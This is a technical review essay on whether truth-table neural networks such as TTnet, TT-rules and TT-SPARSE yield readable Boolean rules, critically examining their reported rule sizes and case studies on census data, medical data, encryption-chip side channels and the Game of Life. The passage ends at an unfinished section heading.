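About 57 bits are enough to specify which threshold function a nine-input unit computes, compared with 512 bits for an arbitrary table. The counting argument is therefore much weaker for threshold functions. It still implies that about 95% of nine-input threshold functions need at least five terms, but no longer that they need fifty.

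In a threshold function, a positive weight can only raise the sum and a negative weight can only lower it, so each variable appears in the shortest DNF either always plain or always with NOT. Such a function has only one shortest DNF, which consists of all its prime implicants, so the problem from the three-input example, where two equally short formulas had no term in common, can't occur.

Threshold functions also have a limit on formula length. Blais and Tan quote a theorem of Quine's that majority has the longest DNF among functions in which turning an input on never turns the output off. Every threshold function becomes one of these if we replace each negatively weighted input with its opposite. So a single weighted sum of nine inputs never needs more than 126 terms, about half of parity's 256. With 16 inputs, the limit is 12,870.

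Where a unit falls between 5 and 126 terms depends on how unequal its weights are. If the nine weights are 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1, each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together. The unit is then comparing a binary number with a cut-off, and never needs more than nine terms. The pixel filter is of this kind, since its weight of 10 outweighs all the others. If the weights are nearly equal, many different combinations of inputs can reach the cut-off, and the DNF has to list them separately. In such cases "add up these nine inputs and see whether at least five are on" describes the unit better than its Boolean formula does, but using that description is close to reading the weights, which the truth table was supposed to make unnecessary.

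The LTT blocks in TTnet don't have these guarantees. One of the design rules in the TT-rules paper is that Benamira and colleagues must make each block non-linear, and they do so by putting a second layer inside it. A two-layer block can compute XOR, and in principle its table can need more than 126 terms. It doesn't have to use this freedom. The paper's block with twenty weights, for example, minimises to a single term:

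x3 AND NOT x0 AND NOT x1 AND NOT x2

One weighted sum could give the same result, with a weight of 1 on x3 and −1 on each of the others. We can work out which tables are possible from a block's architecture, but researchers have to examine actual networks to find out which are likely.

### Which tables do networks produce?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. They set its weights at random, recorded the resulting 128-row table, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

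Some tables came up again and again, although ten billion draws from 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) equally likely tables would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. From the shape of the distribution, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the most likely table is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least likely. They also checked that the network could express almost all of the tables, so limits on what it can compute do not explain the difference.

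The frequent tables were all simple. The main measure of simplicity was how well the column of 128 outputs compresses with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind used in zip files. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured formula length by running Quine–McCluskey on the tables and counting the operations in the minimised formulas. Tables with short formulas also came up more often.

Each simple table is far more likely than each complicated one, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to read trained units. But complicated tables are so much more numerous that a randomly chosen network may still have one. The sample generally contained more different tables at the complicated end. The measures of complexity also disagree in places, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which best captures the regularities of real data.

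The number of layers also affects how complicated the tables are. Going from a single weighted sum to two hidden layers increased the share of complicated tables, but adding more layers after that shifted the distribution back towards simple ones. An LTT block like the one in the TT-rules example has a single hidden layer, so it is in the range where extra depth makes complicated tables more common.

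To test whether the bias seen with random weights carries over to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 118 of the 128 rows and looked at which complete table it produced. The tables that training found most often tended to be those likely under random weights, although the strength of the match depended on the assumed spread of the weights. They also trained networks to reproduce chosen tables from a sample of rows. The networks made more mistakes on unseen rows when the table was more complicated, and they did no better than guessing when it was random.

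That last result suggests, as a rough rule, that a network that gives good answers on new data has probably learned a function with some structure. But the rule applies to the network as a whole, from input to output. A unit in the middle of a truth-table network has no target table of its own, and the network could perform well overall even if some units' tables look arbitrary.

The later paper *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) identifies more precisely what kind of simplicity networks tend towards. A table has low entropy if its output column is mostly 0s or mostly 1s, and networks with random weights produce such tables much more often than coin flips would. This limits the number of terms, since a table with ten 1s never needs more than ten. It doesn't guarantee an enlightening rule, because the ten terms could be ten unrelated rows,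 as in Bender and Butler's chips.

The bias towards simple tables depends on a network's architecture and initialisation, so results from one architecture may not hold for another. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several experiments on Boolean functions, all of which show a bias towards simple ones, and then describes a setting in which the bias disappears. In some very deep networks with large random weights, a tiny difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Researchers call this regime chaotic. In its extreme form, every table is equally likely, and the counting argument applies in full. An LTT block is probably much too shallow for this to happen.

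Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about DNF length in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. They study two-layer networks with discrete weights, in which each hidden unit corresponds to one term of a DNF, so the whole network is a DNF. They measure a function's complexity by the length of its shortest DNF. When the weights are random, the probability that the network computes a given function falls exponentially as this length grows. Only functions with short DNFs are learnable. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, acts as a penalty on DNF length and strengthens the bias towards short DNFs.

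A designer who wants short formulas may not get them from weight decay if the network differs from the one Mingard and colleagues chose. The parts of their network match the parts of a DNF, so a function with many terms needs many hidden units. Other kinds of units can compute some of these functions more simply. "At least five of nine" needs 126 terms in a DNF, but a single weighted sum computes it with nine equal weights. Weight decay wouldn't discourage such a unit and might even encourage it, because it tends to spread weight evenly over inputs that are equally useful.

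None of these experiments measured the units of a trained truth-table network, so they give only indirect evidence about how long its formulas will be. The usual measure of complexity, which Benamira and colleagues define as the sum of the sizes of all a model's rules, doesn't show how long the individual rules are. Ten rules of three literals and one of 300 have the same total as eleven rules of thirty, but a person could easily read all but one of the rules in the first model, while every rule in the second would take some effort. A histogram of each unit's formula length would distinguish the two. For units with nine inputs or fewer, it would take little extra work to make, since the designers already enumerate and minimise every table.

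## How do truth-table networks present their rules, and how short are they?

The TT-rules and TTnet papers report the number of rules in each trained model and their total length. These figures are more direct evidence than experiments on random or ordinary networks can give. Benamira and colleagues claim "global and exact interpretability" for their models. Under limitations, they concede that an older kind of rule learner reaches about the same accuracy with much less complexity.

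### From columns to a vote

TT-rules starts from a spreadsheet and ends with a set of diagrams.

1. The network converts each column to binary inputs. A category such as country of birth becomes one input per country. For a number, the network learns a cut-off during training, such as "more than 11 years of education".
2. LTT blocks slide along these inputs. Each block reads at most nine neighbouring inputs at a time.
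3. A final layer gives each block a weight at each patch, and the weights of the blocks that output 1 decide the answer.
4. After training, a program enumerates every block and minimises its table with Quine–McCluskey.
5. The program copies each formula once per patch and fills in the column names, so 10 blocks and 20 patches make 200 rules.
6. It marks some table rows as don't-cares, which shortens the rules.
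7. It merges blocks whose tables are nearly the same or nearly opposite.
8. It draws each remaining rule as an ROBDD.

The final layer comes in two versions. The "small" version allows only a few weights, all the same size. The "big" version allows any weights, which improves accuracy and lets the model predict numbers as well as categories.

Nobody can determine a rule's complexity in advance, but Benamira and colleagues estimate it at n·2^(n−1) gates for a block with n inputs. This is the length of the DNF for parity, the worst case, and comes to 80 for five inputs and 192 for six. Trained blocks have much shorter rules. On the Adult census data, where blocks read five inputs, the TTnet paper reports an average of 5.6 conditions per rule before any don't-cares are used. A random five-input table needs 7.4 terms on average, nearly all with at least three literals, for a total of more than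 20 literals. On three other data sets, with six inputs per block, the averages were between 16 and 27 conditions per rule. The bias towards simple functions therefore seems to extend to the units of a truth-table network.

Spreadsheets cause a problem that images don't. A block can combine only neighbouring columns, and the order of columns in a spreadsheet is usually arbitrary. If age is in the first column and marital status in the twelfth, no block can use both. Benamira and colleagues get around this by adding shuffled copies of all the columns, so that more pairs become neighbours somewhere. On Adult, this is what it costs:

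| Shuffled copies | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| 10 | 83.9% | 260 | 1,404 |

About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this would be about 76% accurate. Six rules add seven percentage points, and the next 124 add one more.

### Which steps keep the network's answers

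Enumerating, minimising a complete table, inserting column names and converting to diagrams are all exact. The other two steps, using don't-cares and merging, need more care.

Don't-cares for impossible inputs are harmless as long as the data are clean, but TTnet can also get don't-cares from a training method. Whenever a block's internal sum falls in a narrow band around the cut-off, the block outputs 0 or 1 at random. After training, the program treats the table rows in that band as don't-cares. Real people's data can match these rows, and the minimiser uses whichever output makes the formula shorter. The rules stay equivalent to the network when the don't-cares are impossible inputs, but not when they come from this band, because the block's output there is random and a rule has no fixed output to match. Benamira and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule set after the don't-care step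 as equivalent to the network.

Merging uses a score called Truth Table Correlation. Let d be the share of outputs on which two blocks differ. The score should be 1 − d if they mostly agree and −d if they mostly disagree, so that identical blocks score 1 and opposite blocks score −1. The preprint's formula omits a negation and gives d instead of 1 − d for blocks that mostly agree, so identical blocks would score 0 and no pair could score above 0.5. This is presumably a misprint, since the text beside it gives the correct values.

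The program merges two blocks if their score is above 0.9 or below −0.9. It replaces one block with the other's output, or with the opposite of that output. If the comparison runs over the rows of the tables, as the name suggests, two nine-input blocks can differ on 51 of their 512 rows and still be merged.

Blocks that rarely output 1 are a bigger problem. Suppose one five-input block outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and another only when all its inputs are 0. They agree on 30 of 32 rows and score 0.94, so the program would replace one with the other, although they never output 1 together. Since networks tend to produce tables that are mostly 0s, such pairs may not be rare.

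The TTnet paper compares models before and after these optimisations in twelve settings: four data sets, each with no, five or ten shuffled copies. In four settings the number of rules stayed the same, so only the don't-cares had any effect, and accuracy didn't change. In the other eight the program removed rules, and accuracy fell in five, by up to 0.9 percentage points. The don't-cares therefore seem to do almost no harm in practice, while merging changes the model.

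### How long the rule sets are

Complexity below means the total size of all the rules, which the TTnet paper also calls the "number of gates".

The main competitor of TT-rules is the generalised linear rule model, which also adds up weighted rules. Each of its rules joins conditions only with AND, and its training penalises extra rules and conditions. The three data sets below concern income (Adult), reoffending (Compas) and home-equity credit (HELOC).

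| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rules | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | TT-rules, big | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 |
| Adult | TT-rules, small | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| Adult | Generalised linear rules | 85.2% | 16 | 23 |
| Compas | TT-rules, big | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 |
| Compas | TT-rules, small | 66.4% | 13 | 155 |
| Compas | Generalised linear rules | 68.5% | 16 | 20 |
| HELOC | TT-rules, big | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
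| HELOC | TT-rules, small | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |
| HELOC | Generalised linear rules | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |

On Adult, the linear rule model is as accurate as the big TT-rules model, with about a thousandth of the complexity. It is also more accurate than the small TT-rules model, with 23 conditions to its 673. The HELOC result is even less favorable to truth tables. The linear model has 104 rules of one condition each. The big TT-rules model has 807 rules, each combining up to nine inputs, and is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate.

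The two TT-rules models are hard to read for different reasons. The small Adult model has about five conditions per rule, so each rule is easy to read, but there are 130 of them. Rules in the big model average about 80 conditions but use at most nine variables, so each variable must appear about nine times, which makes even one rule hard to read.

The complexity figures for the big model also seem to be rough. On all three data sets, the reported spread in complexity equals the spread in the number of rules multiplied by a constant (on Adult, 12 × 79.5 = 954). This suggests that each complexity figure is the number of rules multiplied by an average rule length, in which case the figures don't reflect how much the lengths vary.

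The comparison with decision trees is even less reliable. The paper reports 398 rules and a complexity of 316,410 for the Adult tree, or 795 conditions per rule. A rule in a decision tree is a path from the root to a leaf, and no path in a tree with 398 leaves can contain more than 397 tests. A binary tree with 398 leaves has 795 nodes, so Benamira and colleagues probably counted the whole tree once for every leaf. These numbers therefore can't support the claim that TT-rules offers a better trade-off than decision trees.

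Don't-cares and merging shorten the rules, but the rules remain long. Together, the two techniques cut the small models' complexity from 909 to 673 on Adult and from 343 to 155 on Compas. The TTnet paper also reports the effect of don't-cares alone, which reduce one compact Adult model from 563 gates to 471 and a breast cancer model from 123 to 71, with accuracy steady at 84.8% and 77.6% respectively. The breast cancer model compares well with a rival network of logic gates, which needed 640 gates to reach 76.1%. On Adult, however, a method called Decision Rule Sets reaches 84.4% with 83 gates in the same comparison.

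The task on the Diabetes data is to predict which of three readmission outcomes a hospital patient will have. The TT-rules paper reports an optimised model with a complexity of about 15,000 and an accuracy of 56.5%. According to the TTnet paper, that model has 1,043 rules and uses ten shuffled copies of the columns. A model without copies reaches 56.7% with 33 rules and 106 conditions, so the extra complexity did not improve accuracy here. Logistic regression scores 58.1%, slightly below the 58.4% of the large unoptimised TT-rules model.

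#### Thousands of genes

Benamira and colleagues respond to the comparison with linear rules by pointing out that the linear rule model doesn't support more than two classes and failed to converge on data about the activity of more than 20,000 genes.

The first of two gene data sets involves predicting a number for lung cancer samples. TT-rules produced 1,064 rules and had an error of 0.029, compared with 0.028 for an ordinary deep network and 0.092 for a linear model, so the rules captured something the linear model missed. On the second data set, TT-rules produced 9,472 rules. In *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making*, Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023) trained this model on head and neck cancer and tested it on melanoma. It scored 83.48%, compared with 83.33% for a linear model.

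The papers present these rule counts as a reduction in the number of features, from 23,689 to 9,472 in the second case, but a single rule can use several features. If each rule used nine genes, 9,472 rules could include every gene three times. Neither paper gives the complexity of the gene models. Benamira and colleagues excluded neural additive models, which draw one graph per feature, from this comparison because they considered 20,000 graphs "barely interpretable". A set of 9,472 Boolean rules does not seem much easier to interpret.

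Even a moderate number of rules is hard to show on a page. The healthcare paper's model for another breast cancer data set has 24 rules, and the paper's figure shows two of them.

### The five diagrams for Adult

The best-known picture of a TT-rules model is much smaller than any of the Adult models in the TT-rules paper's tables. It has five decision diagrams, and the network learned four of them. Before any editing, they reach 83.6% on Adult. They work roughly like this:

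- Add 1 if the person has more than 11 years of education, large capital gains or a capital loss above $258.
- Add 1 if the person is married, and subtract 1 if not.
- Subtract 1 if the person was born in Mexico or Nicaragua.
- Subtract 1 for certain combinations of investment income, working hours and education.

The model predicts an income above $50,000 if the total is above zero.

The third rule is the best case for readability in any of these papers. Benamira and colleagues point out that it ties the model to the United States, and that the model would probably do badly in South America. They didn't test this, but the inference is sensible, and anyone who knows what the columns mean could make it in seconds. Nobody could have made it from the accuracy score or a list of weights without names. The rule is useful because it is short and "born in Mexico" means something outside the model.

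Reading the rules this way can help repair a model. In the rules of a second Adult model in the TTnet paper, Benamira and colleagues found conditions on being Black and being Asian. They removed these conditions, and accuracy rose from 82.28% to 82.43%. The famous figure shows a more favourable example. By their count, its model has eight conditions, while this one has 29 and is less accurate.

They also edited the rules in the figure by hand. They adjusted the cut-off for education, added Peru to the third rule and added a condition labelled "School Prof" to the second. Together, these changes raised the accuracy to 84.0%. Adding Peru made the model slightly more accurate but also extended the bias they warn about. They then wrote the fifth rule themselves. It subtracts a point for certain ages and jobs, and adding it raised the accuracy to 84.6%. For people over 60, this rule also relies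 on Statistical Weight, the census sampling column they criticise elsewhere.

The edited model is a little more accurate than the small TT-rules model, which averages 84.2% with 130 rules. One model on one test set isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that people can sometimes improve a short rule set with fewer extra rules than a larger network would need. The network did not learn all five rules, since one was written by hand. *Neural Network-Based Rule Model With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023), a set of slides for a conference talk, summarises the example as "5 rules – 84% Acc" without mentioning this difference.

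#### Misreadings of a small model

Even this model is easy to misread. Benamira and colleagues, who know it best, make small mistakes when they put its first rule into words. In the figure, the rule tests for capital gains above $12,000 and a capital loss above $258, and the caption describes both as yearly amounts. In their wording, the gains become "$4,200 in investments per month", an amount that belongs to the fourth rule, and the loss becomes $228.

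The "School Prof" condition has a similar problem. The figure presents it as a job, so a reader who trusted the label would conclude that teaching pays well. The Adult data contain no such job, and the condition probably refers to an education level called "Prof-school", which means a professional school such as law or medicine.

The learned model also predicts a low income for every unmarried person, including a surgeon with large capital gains, but this follows only from combining the rules. An unmarried person gets −1 from the second rule, the first rule can add at most 1, and the other two can only subtract, so the total can never be above zero. This is perhaps the most important fact about the model, and finding it takes a little arithmetic even with only four rules.

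### Shorter rules in 2026

The successor model, TT-SPARSE, fixes several of these problems. Soegeng and colleagues tested it on 28 data sets. (All of them are affiliated with a company that sells it.)

Each node in TT-SPARSE chooses its inputs from the whole spreadsheet, so the network doesn't need shuffled copies of the columns. This choice is hard to train because a node either uses a column or doesn't, and gradient-based training needs gradual changes. TT-SPARSE therefore scores every column for every node. When the network computes an answer, each node uses only the k columns with the highest scores. When training adjusts the scores, it treats the choice as a set of probabilities that add up to k, so a column just outside the top k can still move up. Single columns also go directly to the final layer, so simple effects don't need a truth table. After training, a pruning step removes connections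 with small weights.

Soegeng and colleagues also report the average formula length per node, averaged over all 28 data sets.

| Inputs per node | Most terms possible | Average terms | Average literals | Average literals with don't-cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.59 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.33 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.63 | 10.51 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 20 | 5.65 | 19.24 | 7.13 |

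The formulas are well below the maximum length, which again suggests that trained units tend to be simple. But without don't-cares, each extra input nearly doubles the number of literals. If that growth continued, formulas for nodes with nine inputs, the usual limit in TTnet, would average more than 100 literals. TT-SPARSE's formulas are short largely because its nodes have at most six inputs.

In the last column, TT-SPARSE treats input combinations that didn't occur in the training data as don't-cares. For six inputs, this removes almost two thirds of the literals, but the rules may no longer match the network on new data. Soegeng and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, which is true of the middle columns but not of the last one. The complexities they report for whole models use the don't-cares.

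#### Do the nodes need complicated tables?

TT-SPARSE drops the hidden layer that TT-rules requires in each block, so each node is a single weighted sum with a cut-off. Soegeng and colleagues compared these nodes with deeper ones that can produce any truth table. The simple nodes did better on 24 of 27 data sets, and on yes-or-no tasks the deeper nodes added 43 literals to the average model. Letting nodes learn any truth table therefore seems to make models worse overall, at least on spreadsheet data.

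A comparison with DWN, a 2024 network that stores each table directly instead of computing it from weights, supports this. DWN's nodes can hold any table, and Soegeng and colleagues minimised them in a similar way. On data about bank customers, DWN needed 533 literals for an AUC of 0.848, while TT-SPARSE reached 0.910 with 112. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

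It also helps to limit the inputs from the start, rather than train a fully connected layer and prune it until the tables are small enough to enumerate. On a heart disease data set, one version of the pruning approach gave 155 literals and an AUC of 0.902, compared with 11 literals and 0.931 for TT-SPARSE. Soegeng and colleagues explain that a network without the limit spreads information over all its connections, so pruning destroys what it has learned.

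#### Complexity of whole models

TT-SPARSE partly reverses the earlier concession to linear rules. On 14 yes-or-no tasks, its average rank by AUC is 1.5, compared with 3.6 for the generalised linear rule model. It is also shorter on six of them, including Compas, where it has 9 literals against 38 and a slightly higher AUC. On the other eight, the linear model is shorter, often by a lot. On Adult (listed here as "income"), TT-SPARSE has an AUC of 0.915 with 152 literals, and the linear model has 0.896 with 28. Whether the higher AUC justifies about five times as many literals depends on the use. On the seven tasks where the answer is a number, another rule learner, RuleFit, ranks slightly ahead of TT-SPARSE.

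Soegeng and colleagues cite a study of human readers to support the view that people can't understand rule sets with a complexity above 50. By that standard, 8 of the 28 selected TT-SPARSE models are readable. All eight come from data sets with fewer than 5,000 rows, such as those covering 150 irises or 333 penguins. On every larger data set, the selected model has more than 50 literals, though models with fewer literals are available with some loss of accuracy.

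One of the short models predicts heart disease with 15 literals and an AUC of 0.91. It adds 0.97 if exercise brings on chest pain and 1.13 if part of the patient's heart trace is flat. It has one more single condition and two longer rules, and a standard function turns the total into a probability. The longest rule adds 1.40 if any of these holds:

- cholesterol is below 168, and a measure of strain on the heart trace is at least 3
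- the chest pain is not typical angina, and the same measure is at least 3
- the chest pain is neither typical nor atypical angina, and cholesterol is below 168

A doctor would notice that low cholesterol counts towards heart disease here, the opposite of what they would expect. This may be because some hospitals recorded missing measurements as zero and had sicker patients. The doctor couldn't confirm this from the formula alone, but would know to check the cholesterol column.

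## Do the extracted rules match the true rule when it is known?

Nobody knows the true rule for heart disease, so a doctor can judge whether the extracted rules are plausible but not whether they are correct. To test whether extraction works, researchers need a problem whose true rule they already know.

### Encryption chips

Yap, Benamira and colleagues (2023), in *Peek into the Black-Box*, found such a problem in hardware security. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is processing, so a recording of the power consumption, called a trace, can leak information about a secret key. Security evaluators train neural networks on traces from test chips to find out whether a design leaks. They also want to know where the leak is so that the designer can fix it, but an ordinary network doesn't show them.

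Many chips have a defence called masking. The chip draws a random number, the mask, and handles only the mask and the sensitive value XORed with the mask. Engineers call these two numbers shares. Each share alone is random and carries no information about the value, but XORing the two recovers it. The shares leak at different moments in the trace, so a network can succeed only if it combines both moments. Ideally, its formula would join the two moments with XOR.

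Yap and colleagues started with artificial traces of 20 noisy measurements, in which the mask leaked at position 5 and the masked value at position 10. They trained a small TTnet whose filters read nine neighbouring measurements, each reduced to one bit, and extracted the formulas by enumeration and Quine–McCluskey. Only three of the resulting terms had two literals:

- x1 AND NOT x6
- x6 AND NOT x1
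- NOT x1 AND NOT x6

When the filter is at its second position, x1 and x6 are the measurements at 5 and 10. The network still found the key when Yap and colleagues deleted all its other terms, but failed when they removed either variable from these three terms. Versions with one, three and four shares also led to the right positions.

As a control, the mask's leak was moved to position 1, so that no window of nine measurements contained both shares. The network then failed. The layer after the filters only adds their outputs, so a single filter's table has to combine the two shares.

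Another simulation is closer to an evaluator's real work. It had four shares and a deliberate flaw. An extra position leaked two of the shares already combined, so three positions were enough to get the value. The network had learned both routes, and either its three-literal terms for the shortcut or its four-literal terms for the original positions were enough to find the key. However, Yap and colleagues found these terms by checking the combinations they had planted. An evaluator who didn't know about the flaw would have had to find them among all the other terms.

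### From 198 terms to four windows

Real traces are much longer. The main data set, a version of ASCADv1 in which the key is always the same, has 700 measurements per trace. A filter that took them all as input would have a truth table too large to enumerate, so Yap and colleagues put trainable layers before the filters to reduce each window of 100 measurements to one bit. A filter then takes seven bits, x0 to x6, as input.

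A literal in these formulas stands for a learned summary of a window rather than a measurement, because the earlier layers were not converted into formulas. The network learns 60 different summaries of each window and each filter takes only one of them as input, so x1 usually stands for different signals in different formulas.

Minimisation still left too many terms to read, including 198 with exactly four literals. Those 198 terms included all 35 possible combinations of four windows out of seven, so a reader could not tell from the list which windows mattered.

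Yap and colleagues therefore cut the formulas down in three steps and reran the reduced network after each one. They measured success by the average rank of the correct key among 256 candidates, where 0 means the network always ranks it first.

1. **Keep terms of one size.** They ran the network with only its terms of a given length and looked for the shortest length that still found the key. On this data set, only the four-literal terms worked.
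2. **Keep the necessary combinations.** They grouped the terms by the variables they contain, ignoring NOTs. None of the 35 groups was enough alone, so a program removed one group at a time and put it back if the average rank rose to 1 or more. Twelve groups were left.
3. **Trim literals.** They deleted a variable from every term, with or without its NOT, and checked whether the network still worked. It worked without x0, x3 and x4, which left x1, x2, x5 and x6.

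These are the right windows. A standard statistical analysis using the known key finds the mask's leak in x1 and x2 and the masked value's leak in x5 and x6. Four windows chosen at random would be right one time in 35, so this match alone would be modest evidence, but the simulations support the same conclusion. The evidence for x1 is the weakest, because deleting x1 alone raised the correct key's average rank only from 0 to 4.62.

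The order of the steps matters. When Yap and colleagues tried trimming first, they could delete x1, x2 or x6 with hardly any effect, because other terms carried the same information. An evaluator who started by trimming would have missed three of the four correct windows. These windows became individually necessary only after most of the network's terms were gone.

The twelve groups also show that reading the DNF one term at a time can lead to the wrong conclusion. Eight of them contain windows from only one of the two shares. If those windows hold the only leaks, such a term gives no information about the key by itself and can help only through the OR that joins it to other terms in the same filter.

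Two other data sets gave similar results. One, with varying keys, had nine windows, and its four-literal terms used 121 of the 126 possible combinations. The procedure reduced the nine windows to three, but x4 and x8 were interchangeable, so there were two equally good answers. The other data set came from a hardware chip whose main leak is in one place. Its network had 190 three-literal terms, but a single variable was enough, and it represented the window where the statistical analysis also found the leak.

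### The formula that matched the mask

The best result came from a variant of the ASCADv1 network with slightly shifted windows. One group of terms was sufficient this time, the group containing x1, x2, x3 and x5. Deleting x2 and x3 did no harm, and after that a single filter could find the key. Before trimming, the filter's remaining terms were

(x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3 AND x5) OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3 AND NOT x5)

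and after trimming they were

(x1 AND x5) OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x5).

The trimmed formula outputs 1 when x1 and x5 agree. This is XOR with its output flipped, and the next layer can undo the flip with a negative weight. The mask leaks in the window of x1 and the masked value leaks in the window of x5, so an engineer who knows about masking would recognise the formula immediately. None of the census or medical rules is confirmed as clearly.

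Yap and colleagues overstate slightly when they say the network learned the exact masking countermeasure. The chip XORs two eight-bit numbers, while the formula compares two one-bit summaries, and it isn't clear which property of the shares those summaries capture. They also present this as their best case. Their first ASCADv1 network used four windows when two would have been enough, and networks that start from different random weights learn different functions.

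### What the deletions cost

The XOR formula disagrees with the one it came from on six of the sixteen combinations of x1, x2, x3 and x5, because the two original terms output 1 on two combinations and the trimmed terms do so on eight. The earlier steps had already removed most of the network's other terms. The short formula is readable because Yap and colleagues deleted parts of the network. They claim an exact and global interpretation, but only the original, unreadable formulas are exact.

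Rerunning the reduced network is still a much better check than judging a formula by eye, because it shows that the remaining rule is sufficient to find the key. That may be all an evaluator needs, since a pair of windows that reveals the key is a leak whatever else the network does, but it isn't enough to predict the network's answers. The reduced network can also be much less reliable on each trace than the original and still pass, because it pools evidence from thousands of traces.

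Yap and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of terms. The first step may depend on which of several equally short formulas the minimiser returns, and the second depends on the order in which the program tries the groups.

Truth-table networks also need far more traces than ordinary ones to find the key:

| Data | Truth-table network | Ordinary convolutional network |
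|---|---|---|
| ASCADv1, fixed key | 7,222 | 191 |
| Hardware chip | 50,000 | 831 |

For the ASCADv1 network, training took under seven minutes and converting the filters into formulas took about five seconds. The three reduction steps took over three and a half hours, although each filter had only seven inputs. Yap and colleagues recommend the method only to people who care more about interpretation than efficiency.

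Gradient visualisation, the method used for comparison, estimates how strongly each measurement affects a network's output. It works on many kinds of network and assigns a value to each measurement instead of to windows of 100. It showed nothing useful on the ASCADv1 truth-table network, which had overfitted its training data. On a version trained for less time, its two highest peaks were informative. However, a peak shows only that a measurement matters, while a formula can also show how two measurements combine.

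### Planted Boolean functions

Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid the reduction problem by learning the formula first and building the network from it. Their method estimates how often flipping each input changes the output, picks the few inputs with the most influence, and uses Espresso to fit a short DNF to them. It then fits another small DNF to the examples the first one gets wrong and joins the two with XOR. It can repeat this step up to 20 times. Finally, it translates the resulting circuit into a neural network that gives the same output as the circuit on every binary input, so extraction can't introduce errors.

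To test the method, they planted random functions like the ones they gave to Espresso alone. The functions depended on 6 to 15 inputs, hidden among 12 to 23, with 20 examples of each kind. The percentages below show the average share of rows each method got right in a selection of their settings.

| Inputs (relevant ones) | Rows seen | Inputs per step | Their method | Espresso alone | Ordinary trained network |
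|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 12 (8) | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| 15 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| 20 (15) | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| 20 (8) | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | no answer | 100% |

The method nearly recovers the planted table in the first setting, where each step can use as many inputs as matter. Eight relevant inputs have 256 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 rows misses about five of them. The 0.7% error is about two combinations, so most of it probably comes from combinations that weren't in the sample. In the other settings, the limit on inputs per step was too low, and someone working on a real problem wouldn't know how many inputs matter.

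In the last row, the method had the complete truth table and still got 8% of it wrong, because no step could use all eight relevant inputs together. The formula describes the network perfectly, so it has the same errors about the target. With the encryption chips, by contrast, the final XOR had the right form for the chip but no longer matched the network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios say that their certificate covers only what the network computes, not whether the learned rule is true.

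These tests can't show whether a person would recognise a recovered rule, because a random table has no meaning to recognise. Even a perfectly recovered rule would usually be a long formula that looks arbitrary.

### The Game of Life

The Game of Life is a better test in this respect because its rule fits in a sentence. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) states that a cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three becomes alive, and a cell with any other number dies. The truth table for this rule has nine inputs and 512 rows.

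In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a network of logic gates on all 512 rows. Each gate reads two inputs, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. The trained circuit reproduces the rule perfectly, and familiar shapes such as gliders move correctly across larger grids. Because the training data contained every possible case, this shows that the network can represent the rule exactly, but not that it can learn the rule from only some of the cases.

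The learned circuit has 336 active gates out of a possible 3,199, not counting gates that only pass on one of their inputs. A person who knows the rule can build a circuit for it from 26 gates, using 17 to add up the neighbours, 7 to check whether the total is two or three, and 2 to take the cell's own state into account. The learned circuit is about thirteen times as large. Miotti and colleagues print it as a diagram but don't point to any part that counts neighbours.

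Some of the 336 gates may be useless. In another experiment, a circuit trained to produce a checkerboard pattern had 22 active gates, but only five were connected to the output. The paper doesn't report how many gates in the Game of Life circuit are connected to its output.

Minimising the full table doesn't reveal the rule either. Its shortest DNF has 84 terms of eight literals each, or 672 literals in total. Each of the 56 ways to have exactly three live neighbours needs its own term, and so does each of the 28 ways for a live cell to have exactly two. A reader might eventually notice that the terms list every possible group of two or three live neighbours, but would have to infer from this that the rule depends on a count.

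A decision diagram does better, needing only 26 tests if it tests the neighbours first and the cell itself last. Its branches then track the number of live neighbours found so far. A program that searches for counting rules would miss this rule unless it first separated live cells from dead ones, because the cell's own state isn't part of the neighbour count.

The five-gate checkerboard circuit is short enough for anyone to trace. Miotti and colleagues call their method a step towards interpretable structures, and this circuit is the best example of that. However, the pattern comes from running the circuit in each of 256 cells for 20 steps. It spreads from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, although nothing in the design favours that direction. They report seeing this when they ran the circuit, rather than working it out from the gates.

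## Does combining hundreds of tables defeat inspection?

Most truth-table networks have far more parts than the five-gate checkerboard circuit. Combining the parts makes a network harder to read in three separate ways:

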